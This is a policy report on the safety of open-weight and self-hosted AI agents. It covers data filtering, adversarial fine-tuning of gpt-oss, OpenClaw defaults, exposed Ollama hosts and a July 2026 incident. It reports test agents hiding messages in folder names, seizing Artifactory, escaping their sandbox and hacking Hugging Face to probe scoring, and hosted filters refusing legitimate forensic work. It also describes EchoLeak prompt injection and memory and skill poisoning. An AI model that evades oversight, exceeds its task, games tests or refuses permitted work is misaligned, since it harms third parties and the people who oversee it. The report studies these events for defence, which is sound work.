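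Filtering the training data is also the usual safeguard for AI models that work with genes and proteins instead of ordinary text. For example, the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Nobody had tested how well this kind of filtering withstands further training until *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) did so in October.

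### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of the documents. They don't expect it to work for general tendencies, such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests, because a model can show these without specific knowledge. Much dangerous biology is specialist knowledge of the precise kind, and most people who use an agent to write software or sort their mail wouldn't notice if it were missing.

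Hacking depends more on skill. To break into a program, an agent reads the code, looks for a mistake, writes a test of its guess and tries again if that fails. A programmer fixing a bug does much the same. A developer could filter out manuals on attacking software, but the remaining code would still teach most of the underlying skill. Filtering out the code too would ruin the model for programming, one of the main things people want from an agent.

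Proud and Fram's work on Perl gives some idea of how closely such skills are connected. When they edited every layer of a model to remove Perl, three of five runs damaged Bash beyond the permitted limit before removing enough Perl. They then added Bash to the skills the model was supposed to keep, but all five new runs still damaged Bash first. These experiments removed a skill from a finished model, so they don't prove that filtering would fail in the same way. An attack and an authorised security test are probably even harder to separate than Perl and Bash, which are different languages, because the attack and the test can use identical code.

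Dangerous and legitimate knowledge overlap in biology too. Every method in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison made the model worse at biology as well as medicine. A filter aimed at dangerous virology would probably make a model less useful to legitimate virologists, but it would affect far fewer users.

### What a model lacks, an agent can look up

An agent with a browser can look up what filtering kept its model from learning, so this weakness of filtering matters more for agents than for chatbots. O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models 1,000 biology questions, each answerable from the summary of a scientific paper. The models did well when the summary was in the prompt. Adding a defence that disrupts the processing of harmful material largely prevented this, but no model resisted when the researchers combined the summaries with hostile further training.

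An agent with search tools can read far more papers than an amateur would, connect them and explain the parts the amateur can't follow. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person can also search for whatever an agent finds, so the model may add little, which is a fair objection for a single fact. When OpenAI deliberately tried to make gpt-oss dangerous in biology, the two main reasons its scores rose were that it had access to a browser and that it had stopped refusing.

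A provider can use the same weakness to its advantage by running a filtered model for everyone and connecting it to a library of sensitive research only for users it trusts. A developer that publishes the weights can't control what information users give each copy.

### Testing a deliberately worsened copy

None of these defences can guarantee that a released model stays safe, but a developer can test how dangerous the model might become, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They applied OpenAI's own training methods to the larger gpt-oss model and did not release the resulting models.

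Training that rewarded compliance easily removed the model's refusals, bringing the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% with little or no loss of general ability. Wallace and colleagues then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it with a web browser and specialist data. For hacking, they used 264 competition puzzles in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text by, for example, breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program.

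The worsened copy improved substantially in biology. It beat o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time, by one point on one of the company's four main tests and trailed it on the other three. On outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than a browsing version of the open model DeepSeek R1. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

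The extra training made almost no difference to hacking performance. The original model never refused during these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. Neither version could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on an approach that was working.

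If that is right, the hacking result was likely to go out of date quickly. Developers are trying to fix those weaknesses so that agents can do ordinary work, and a model that overcomes them will probably get better at hacking even if nobody trains it for attacks. The US government's 2026 tests of GLM-5.2, an open model, are consistent with this, since it could already develop some working exploits.

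OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests before the release and concluded that even the worsened copy fell short of "High", which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it also published the study's weaknesses. The specialist training data was fairly small, the agent software was simple, and the testers didn't try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined attacker might get further. Wallace and colleagues also didn't worsen the competing open models in the same way, so their comparison probably overstates how much danger gpt-oss added to what was already available.

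This kind of testing doesn't make the released model less useful, because the developer changes only a private copy. But the developer has to fund it, and a small company may not be able to afford to imitate an attacker with millions of dollars. The testing protects people only if the developer is willing to hold the model back after a bad result.

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile further training before release. In November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) called for such tests to be a necessary step in any open-weight release. It also recommends that developers test what happens when people compress a model, merge it with others or use it to train a new one, because current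 safeguards typically fail under these changes too.

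## What happens to safety settings and security fixes on users' own machines

Changing a safety setting usually takes less effort than removing a model's safety training. It can mean editing one line of a file, and some settings are permissive by default. Leaving an agent open to the internet mostly endangers the owner's mail, passwords and money, while the risk from removing a model's refusals falls mostly on other people.

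### OpenClaw's defaults

The table lists OpenClaw's main safety settings as its documentation described them during 2026. The operator is whoever runs the installation.

| Setting | Default | Who can change it | What a loose setting exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Off for commands on the user's own machine | Operator | Any command the model proposes runs at once |
| Sandbox | Off | Operator | Commands can reach the user's files and programs |
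| Authentication | On, with a token that setup creates | Operator | Anyone who can reach the gateway may be able to instruct the agent |
| Local-only network access | On for ordinary installations, off for container images | Operator, or whoever prepared the container | Strangers can try to log in or exploit a flaw |
| Plugin check | On, and blocks anything it rates critical | Operator, with an override | A plugin's code runs inside the gateway |

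OpenClaw's two loosest defaults reinforce each other by letting commands run without user approval and outside a sandbox. OpenClaw says it deliberately chose not to require approval because it assumes a machine with one trusted user. Its security audit, a command that checks an installation for risky settings, reports this setting as a warning but doesn't change it.

OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduced a compromise called auto mode. Commands on an approved list run immediately, and a second AI model reviews the rest. The reviewer can allow low-risk commands one at a time but must pass anything uncertain to a person. The project did not make auto mode the default, saying it wanted to protect people "without taking away operator choice". The reviewer can be a provider's model even if the agent's main model is local. Using a provider's model probably improves the reviewer's judgement, but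 it means sending the provider the commands under review.

An agent can change some of OpenClaw's configuration itself, but the tool it uses for this blocks changes to the approval settings. This may not protect much, since an agent with unrestricted command-line access can presumably change those settings another way. OpenClaw also treats anyone who can edit its files as a trusted operator, which would include malware running under the user's account.

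Some defaults have become stricter. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, an outside review published on GitHub, found that the gateway did not authenticate connections from the same computer. By May, setup was creating a token even for those connections. Access is local-only by default except in container images, which package a program so that it runs the same way on any machine. OpenClaw still ships these open to outside connections and tells users to add authentication.

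A fully local deployment has two further weaknesses. OpenClaw advises against giving small or old models access to tools or untrusted mail, because prompt injection works on them more often. Some programs that serve local models can also treat text in an email as the hidden markers that separate the user's words from the system's instructions, so an attacker could forge an instruction. Hosted providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic remove these markers themselves. OpenClaw strips the common ones before the text reaches the model, but the operator can switch this protection off.

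### Users of providers' agents switch off approvals too

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, according to an Anthropic account that The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40%.

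So even with a strict default, a lot of work goes unsupervised, and more of it does as people get used to the agent. These figures are shares of sessions, not of people, and some of those users may have put the agent in a sandbox first. There is no comparable figure for how many OpenClaw users turn prompts on. Anthropic can measure this because Claude Code depends on its service, while OpenClaw collects only optional, anonymous statistics.

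OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, also has no network access by default, and on a user's computer it works inside a sandbox that usually confines it to the current project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code and Codex both run on the user's machine, so a developer can ship strict defaults without running the agent software on its own servers. OpenClaw could adopt strict defaults in its next release. A provider can make an approval compulsory only if it runs the whole agent itself.

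### What the Ollama scan found

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on your own computer. By default it accepts connections only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by security researchers at SentinelLABS working with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 hosts exposed this way in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning.

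Many of these hosts were reachable only briefly, and the researchers saw 36% of them exactly once. About 13%, or roughly 23,000, appeared in more than 100 observations each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The total may count some machines more than once, because home internet addresses can change.

If an exposed host has no authentication, a stranger can use its model to write spam or phishing emails, for example. The owner pays for the electricity, and no AI provider sees the requests. Attackers also benefit if the host is on a home connection, because websites tend to treat traffic from homes as coming from ordinary people.

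Just over 48% of the hosts advertised tool use. SentinelLABS considers tool use combined with weak authentication the most severe risk it found, because an attacker might be able to run commands as well as generate text. But advertising tool use means only that the model can output a request to use a tool. Ollama supplies the model, and separate agent software has to carry out the request, so 48% is better read as an upper limit on the share of these hosts that were part of an agent than as an estimate.

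SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, about one in 870, with a standard "uncensored" prompt that told the model to drop its safety rules. This probably undercounts the hosts running models without safeguards, because SentinelLABS could see only prompts that the hosts revealed and looked only for standard wording. The count would also miss people running models with their safety training already removed, who would have no need for such a prompt.

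The scan also didn't detect machines whose owners had kept the default, or those behind a firewall. Without a count of those machines, nobody can use the scan to estimate how often users undo the safe setting. The exposed hosts would be under 2% of all machines running Ollama during the study if there were 10 million, but 35% if there were only 500,000. The scan is good evidence that a safe default doesn't prevent exposure on a large scale, but it provides little evidence about the typical user.

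No one can shut down all these hosts centrally. In one breakdown, 32% were on the networks of large cloud companies, which can disable a customer's machine, and another 32% were on telecom or home networks, where often no one can. The researchers could not classify 16%. Because 48% of the hosts had a model in the same compressed format, a flaw in how software handles that format could affect tens of thousands of machines, and each owner would have to fix it separately.

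### Why counts of exposed OpenClaw installations differ

Published counts of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet range from about 20,000 to 500,000. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gave one of the first counts. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reported more than 40,000 after one day of scanning. The security vendor Penligent traced two larger press figures, 135,000 and 220,000, to later readings of SecurityScorecard's live dashboard. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites about 500,000 for late March. But CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that a search of Censys data on 31 March found 63,070.

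| Date in 2026 | Installations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys, from the titles of login pages |
| 9 February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, from icons and security certificates |
| February | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's dashboard |
| Later reading | Over 220,000 | The same dashboard |
| Late March | About 500,000 | "Live checks" cited by *ASTELD* |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys, from several signs of the software |

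Some of the increase came from OpenClaw's rapid spread. Censys saw exposed installations rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. SecurityScorecard's count kept climbing after its first scan as more people installed the software. It had expected that scan to find most of the exposed machines, as usually happens with a known flaw.

Two counts from late March differ about eightfold, which growth can't explain, so some of the difference must come from method. In January, for instance, Censys searched for page titles with two of the project's earlier names, so it would have missed installations that already showed the name OpenClaw. SecurityScorecard counted installations rather than addresses, and found 40,214 installations at 28,663 addresses. CyberDesserts notes that two search methods can give results that differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day.

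CyberDesserts calculates a fall of about 53%, from 135,000 to 63,070, and credits operators who updated or closed off their installations. Many probably did, but the two counts come from different companies. Starting from 220,000, the fall would be 71%, and if the figure of 500,000 is right, exposure went up.

"Exposed" installations also differ widely in how open they are to attack. Most of those Censys found in January required a token, so a stranger could see the login page but not use the agent. SecurityScorecard classed 35.4% of those it observed as vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* puts the vulnerable share at 63%, citing the same company's research. The lower figure matches a later version of SecurityScorecard's report, which listed about 15,200 vulnerable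 addresses out of 42,900.

Most of the exposed installations seem to have been on rented servers. In February, 45% were on Alibaba Cloud and 24.5% on DigitalOcean, according to the GitHub review. About half of those in the March count were on three Chinese cloud services. Installations on rented servers are easier to deal with than exposed Ollama hosts in people's homes, because a cloud company can warn the customer or block the connection. The counts therefore provide very little information about the many people who run OpenClaw on a laptop or a Mac Mini at home.

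### Repairing a flaw in OpenClaw and one in Copilot

Accepting only local connections doesn't always protect an agent, as the flaw CVE-2026-25253 in OpenClaw shows. OpenClaw's control page could take a gateway address from a link and connect to it without the user's confirmation, which sent the user's access token to whoever controlled that address. With the token, a malicious web page could connect back to the user's gateway, turn off the safety controls and run commands. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the attack worked even on gateways that accepted only local connections, because the user's browser made the connection.

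Two people found the flaw independently. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)*, written by one of them, says the project fixed it quickly by making the control page ask before connecting to a new address. The fix came out on 29 January 2026 in version 2026.1.29. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published its entry, *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), on 1 February. The University of Toronto, which dates public disclosure to 3 February, knew of no confirmed widespread attacks.

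After the fix was published, each user still had to install the new version, and anyone whose token might have leaked also had to replace the token. According to OpenClaw's *Automatic updates*, the updater is off by default. A user who turns it on also needs to run the gateway as a managed background service, because a gateway started by hand in a terminal can show an update notice but won't install the update.

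The best available evidence on how quickly people updated is SecurityScorecard's report of 9 February, 11 days after the fix. About 78% of the installations exposed to the internet still showed one of the software's two earlier names, so they were probably running versions without the fix. Techzine also reported that most were on older versions. But people who leave an agent exposed may be slower than average to update it, and 11 days isn't long. No one seems to have published a curve of the share of updated installations over the following months.

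The equivalent case for a provider-run assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions, and put private information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then request the image, sending the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

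Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May, and the flaw became public in June. Customers did not need to install anything, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had been attacked. But affected customers had been vulnerable for about four months without knowing it, and they could not have fixed Copilot themselves.

Whether self-hosted or provider-run agents leave users vulnerable for longer depends on how long the fix takes and how quickly users install it. Suppose a provider takes 120 days to fix a flaw, roughly as Microsoft did, and the fix reaches all users at once. A self-hosted project releases its fix after 5 days, and half of the remaining users install it every 30 days. The average user of the self-hosted agent is then vulnerable for 5 + 30/ln 2, or about 48 days. If half of the remaining users install it every 90 days instead, the average is about 135 days, which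 is longer than the provider's 120.

The provider's 120 vulnerable days all come before the flaw is public, when few attackers know about it. Nearly all of the self-hosted project's vulnerable time comes after the fix is public, which is more dangerous because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. An AI model can now do some of that work cheaply, as GLM-5.3 did with published fixes for Firefox. Slow updates are therefore becoming more dangerous, which is a strong argument for automatic updates.

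OpenClaw also classifies some problems differently from Microsoft, which treated EchoLeak as a critical vulnerability. OpenClaw usually closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a control such as authentication, the sandbox or a tool restriction. EchoLeak got around several of Microsoft's protections, so a similar attack on OpenClaw might still qualify. But if an email merely persuades an agent to do something its operator has allowed, OpenClaw considers that a reason to tighten the settings, which the operator has to work out without help from an update.

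### Attacks through memory, identity and skills

A fully updated agent can still follow files that an attacker has altered. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a Mac Mini running OpenClaw, connected to Gmail, local files and the payment service Stripe. They used accounts they controlled and Stripe's test mode, so nobody lost money or private data.

The researchers chose 12 harmful outcomes, including emailing a passport scan to an attacker, issuing refunds without review and permanently deleting mail. In most tests they planted something in the agent's files in one session, then sent a request in a later session that could trigger the harm. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. They ran 88 test cases five times on each of four hosted models.

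In some tests, the researchers planted false memories. For example, they got the agent to record that it regularly made batch refunds, then asked it to do "the usual refund pass". In other tests, they changed the files that describe the agent and its owner, for instance by listing an attacker's web address as the owner's backup location. They also installed skills with harmful instructions or code. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

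| Model | Nothing planted | Malicious skill | False memory | Altered identity files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 55.4 | 44.2 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0 | 57.7 | 80.8 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 75.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7 | 88.5 | 89.2 | 85.4 |

A better model helped against most attacks, but much less against malicious skills, because its protection depended on where the skill put the harmful instructions. When they were in text that the model read, Opus 4.6 carried them out in only 3.3% of cases. When they were in a program that the skill ran, the attack succeeded every time. In one case, a skill for looking up internet addresses returned the right answer while its program deleted the agent's whole workspace in the background. The model never read the program, so its safety training could not prevent the deletion.

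Wang and colleagues then tried several defences. A security skill that made the agent go through a checklist before acting worked best on Sonnet 4.5. It cut the attacks' success rate to 17.5% for false memories and 9.2% for altered identity files, but only to 63.8% for malicious skills. They also told the agents to get the owner's approval before changing their memory and identity files. Averaged across the four models, harmful changes fell from 87% to 5%. Harmless changes, such as recording a new contact, fell from 100% to 13% or less, so users would lose much of the benefit of an agent that remembers things.

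These rates don't account for the difficulty of reaching the agent, because the researchers sent it the planting messages directly through Telegram and installed the malicious skills themselves. A real attacker would first have to get a message past OpenClaw's pairing system, hide the instructions in something the agent reads, or persuade the user to install a skill. The success rate for the whole attack would therefore be lower, perhaps much lower.

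The experiment also used a mixed deployment, with all four models running on providers' servers, so it doesn't compare self-hosted agents with provider-run ones. Whatever filters the providers applied did not stop the attacks. A provider-run agent with a long-term memory could have the same weakness. The provider could, however, inspect or restrict skills for all its users and run their code on a machine that didn't hold the user's files. With OpenClaw, the operator has to set up a sandbox to get similar protection. Approval prompts might not help much with a skill like the address lookup, because the user would see a request to run a program they had chosen to install.

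### How many skills are malicious

The experiment shows why the safety of available skills matters. In early 2026, the security firm Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found at least one security issue in 1,467 of them (36.8%). It confirmed 76 as malicious, about 2% of those scanned.

Other accounts of the Snyk study often confuse skills that have security issues with skills confirmed to be malicious. Wang and colleagues cite it under a title that describes 1,467 "malicious payloads", and CyberDesserts describes the 36% as a rate of prompt injection. But a security issue can be a careless mistake, such as handling a password badly. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills, but there may have been more. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate study by Koi Security that counted 341 malicious skills.

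A user who installed one skill at random from Snyk's sample would have had about a 2% chance of getting a confirmed malicious one. For a user who installed ten at random, the chance of getting at least one would have been about 18%. Real users don't choose at random, so their risk depends on how popular the malicious skills are, which these totals don't show.

The harm can be ordinary computer crime. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a Trend Micro report on OpenClaw skills that spread Atomic, a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs. Removing such a skill from the registry does not delete installed copies or recover any passwords they have already sent to an attacker.

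OpenClaw tells users to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can change them. That is sensible advice, but few users can read code well enough to decide whether to trust it. Checking skills before publication would help those who can't, whether the agent runs on their own machine or a provider's.

### What outsiders can find and repair in public code

Public code lets outsiders look for flaws before attackers exploit them. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examined 470 security advisories about OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026, more than six a day. There may have been so many because the software was unusually unsafe, because unusually many people were inspecting it, or both. Providers don't publish comparable lists for the private parts of their agents, so a shorter public list would not show that those agents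 are safer.

Just over half of the advisories concerned the gateway or its connections to messaging apps. One recurring mistake was to identify a trusted sender by a detail that the sender could change, such as a display name. Another 77 advisories concerned the system that controls which commands may run. It checked commands by their text, and researchers kept finding ways to rewrite forbidden commands so that it didn't detect them.

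Fixing these flaws one at a time may not be enough. Suwansathit and colleagues found three separate flaws, none rated critical, that an attacker could combine to run commands on the host without logging in. They blame OpenClaw's design, which handles trust decisions separately in each part of the program. Outsiders could see this problem because they could read all the code, but fixing it would take a redesign, which is harder for volunteers to contribute than a small repair.

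Outsiders can also check alarming claims. The GitHub review of SecurityScorecard's report tested five further vulnerabilities listed on the company's dashboard and found that none was exploitable in the current code. It also corrected the claim that OpenClaw accepted outside connections "out of the box", which was true only of the container setup, not of an ordinary installation. However, the review says that running tools requires human confirmation by default, while OpenClaw's later documentation says the opposite, so either the default changed or the review was wrong.

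Aim Labs found EchoLeak without access to Copilot's private code, so public code isn't essential for finding flaws. It matters more for fixing them. A company with capable programmers could have fixed its own copy of OpenClaw as soon as it learned of CVE-2026-25253, while Copilot's customers had to wait for Microsoft. Most people can't repair their own software and would have had to wait either way. Inspecting an agent's public code also can't reveal behaviour hidden in the weights of a downloaded model.

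Inspecting the code helps less with bad settings. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026), an October study of security reports about OpenClaw, found that access problems were the largest category, making up 35.3% of the weaknesses it classified. They included exposed gateways, weak authentication and permissive defaults. One user complained that the agent had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Developers can fix some of these problems by changing a default, but the operator can always change it back.

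Organisations can gain some of a provider's advantages while still self-hosting. OpenClaw advises companies whose staff share an agent to run it on a dedicated machine with its own accounts, and to keep personal accounts off that machine. An administrator could then turn on the sandbox, choose which skills to allow and install updates for everyone. Staff would have less freedom than people running their own copies, and the company would still depend on its administrator to act quickly. Someone using OpenClaw at home has to do all of this alone, probably with less time and knowledge than an administrator.

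## The case for user control and local models

People may run their own agents because they want privacy, a model that nobody else can change or withdraw, the freedom to study and repair it, less dependence on a few companies, or help with legitimate work that providers refuse. They get most of these benefits only if the model also runs on their own hardware. Running an agent takes work, though, and people who leave one exposed to the internet can end up less safe than a provider's customers.

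### Privacy

In a fully local deployment, no AI company receives the text the model reads, so none can store it, lose it or train on it. Users don't have to rely on a provider's word about what it keeps, which matters more when customers doubt what providers do with their data. In September, Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both facing public disputes over what customer data their systems had accessed and retained.

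But the agent's tools still use the network. If a user asks a local agent to research an illness, the search provider receives queries about that illness.

Some hosted services now offer a similar kind of privacy. Providers have long encrypted data in storage and in transit, but a model normally has to process it unencrypted. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, uses confidential computing to protect data during processing. The hardware shields the data in memory, in principle even from the machine's owner. Cohere says neither it nor the cloud company can see what customers send, and it plans to publish the software that serves the model so that auditors can check for logging or leaks.

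If this works as described, customers get much of the privacy of a local model without buying the hardware. But a provider that can't see requests can't review them for misuse, unless it runs its checks inside the protected hardware. Private hosting therefore gives up some of the monitoring that is supposed to make provider-run agents safer.

### Continuity

A downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it, while a hosted one can disappear overnight, as Fable 5 did in June, or become less useful for a particular job. Jacob Krell, who works on AI security at Suzu Labs, said in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of attack code. He can do that only while Anthropic offers Opus 4.6, whereas he could keep using an open-weight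 model for as long as he had a machine to run it.

That machine may be the main obstacle. In October, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. The smallest compressed copy is 233 GB (Bartlett, 2026, *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*), far too big for an ordinary home computer. As with GLM-5.3, most people who want to use it will depend on a host, but they can switch hosts, which Fable 5's users could not do.

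### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The best evidence that a local model can help with work that providers refuse comes from a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it never planned to release, could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and prove it by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI reduced their refusals and turned off the filters it uses for customers.

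The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a program on OpenAI's network that fetched and stored packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in earlier training runs began leaving each other notes in Artifactory in May and had reached the internet through it by 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run didn't need to stop. Artifactory crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

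The next day agents began exchanging messages again, this time by hiding them in folder names. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board by 13 July and posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

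Agents first regained internet access on 8 July, again through Artifactory. On 10 July one found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. On 11 July agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

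OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents did this. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described them as trying to steal the answers to the test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board, but wrongly expected the scoring program to check how each agent had obtained its flag. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. METR based this on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them read by AI agents that it calls often unreliable, so its account of the motive is less certain than the order of events. In the transcripts, some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

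### How Hugging Face investigated

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring but did not know who was behind it. To work out what the attacker had done, its staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says they first tried leading models through commercial services. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code.

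Hugging Face didn't name those models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is correct, the filters probably blocked work that Anthropic meant to allow, since the company considers it benign to take malware apart to study it.

The staff then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Neither the attacker data nor the credentials in the log left its systems. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

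An alert on 19 July about other activity on OpenAI's network led the company to stop the tests. It connected its agents to the break-in only the next day, when credentials it had found in the agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face.

### What each company's control achieved

OpenAI held the only copies of the models, ran the agent software and could stop any test, but it did not prevent the harm because staff missed or misjudged the warning signs for about two months. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that known methods for controlling agents would have prevented the incident, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

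The incident is much weaker evidence about the agents that OpenAI's customers use, because the company had removed most of the usual safeguards from the models involved. OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that its normal agent software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to break into outside systems by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are OpenAI's own results, but it would be surprising if the safeguards made no difference.

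Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it also stopped all use and training of the research prototype and of models derived from it, which would be impossible with published weights. It had done this by 25 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. If a company can overlook a version on its own computers for several days, tracking down copies on other people's computers looks even less realistic.

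GLM-5.2 clearly helped Hugging Face, but nobody measured by how much. The company compared the time its investigation took with the time such work usually takes, not with a second investigation of the same log. It also has a commercial interest in open models, and unusually good access to the hardware and expertise needed to run one. Still, the refusals did happen. Hugging Face itself says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable local model tested and ready before an attack.

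### Would trusted access have worked as well?

Providers can also reduce wrongful refusals by checking customers in advance and loosening the filters for those they trust. OpenAI does this through Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic through Project Glasswing. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's scheme only after the attack, and no one seems to have tested whether earlier membership would have been enough.

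If a provider had already vetted Hugging Face, refusals would probably not have been a problem, because the provider would have had a better basis for telling an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face might also have got access to a stronger model than GLM-5.2.

Hugging Face's data would still have left its own systems, including credentials that the attacker had stolen. Under OpenAI's scheme, that data would have gone to the company whose agents were responsible for the attack. This could have been useful, because an OpenAI server's name appeared in Hugging Face's investigation and OpenAI might have recognised it several days sooner. But few victims would choose to depend on the source of an attack for help in investigating it.

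The agents needed less than 13 hours, over a weekend, so a company that applied for access after discovering the break-in could easily be too late. A local model also takes preparation, because the company needs hardware and someone who knows how to use it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders not to assume that their investigation tools will work on real attack material. Defenders could test the tools beforehand on the logs of an old incident.

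Smaller defenders may not qualify for trusted access or even know that it exists. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face said that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Users of open models still have to pay for the machines to run them. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a small company could manage with a 27-billion-parameter model. Nobody answered that question, but another reader replied that GLM-5.2 itself would run on four of NVIDIA's small Spark computers, which a small company might be able to afford.

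For a company of Hugging Face's size, trusted access arranged in advance would probably have been enough for the analysis, but it would have given less privacy, and the provider could have withdrawn it. A company that can afford both has good reason to keep a local model for material that must not leave its systems.

### Do defenders gain more from wide access?

On 1 July, shortly before the break-in, security researcher Joshua Saxe made a broader case for defenders in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026). He points out that the same model can help an attacker find a flaw and help a defender fix it. He thinks defenders can gain more because there are far more of them, they have far more computing power, and they control the systems under attack. They can check software with AI before releasing it, while an attacker has to wait until it is in use.

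Saxe also argues that skilled attackers have less to gain from AI than defenders do. A well-funded team can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means, so AI gives it few new targets. Defenders are already losing, so they have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly. As evidence, he notes that AI has been able to help with scams and phishing for a few years without revolutionising attackers' operations.

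The argument depends on defenders adopting the tools, and Saxe himself says the important questions are who adopts them, how and how fast. Defenders' numbers help less than they seem to, because defenders protect different systems. If 95% of 10,000 hospitals and local councils promptly used AI to repair their systems, the other 500 would still be exposed, and an attacker with automated agents could try every one. Large companies also own most of the defenders' computing power, and they won't necessarily use it to protect a hospital.

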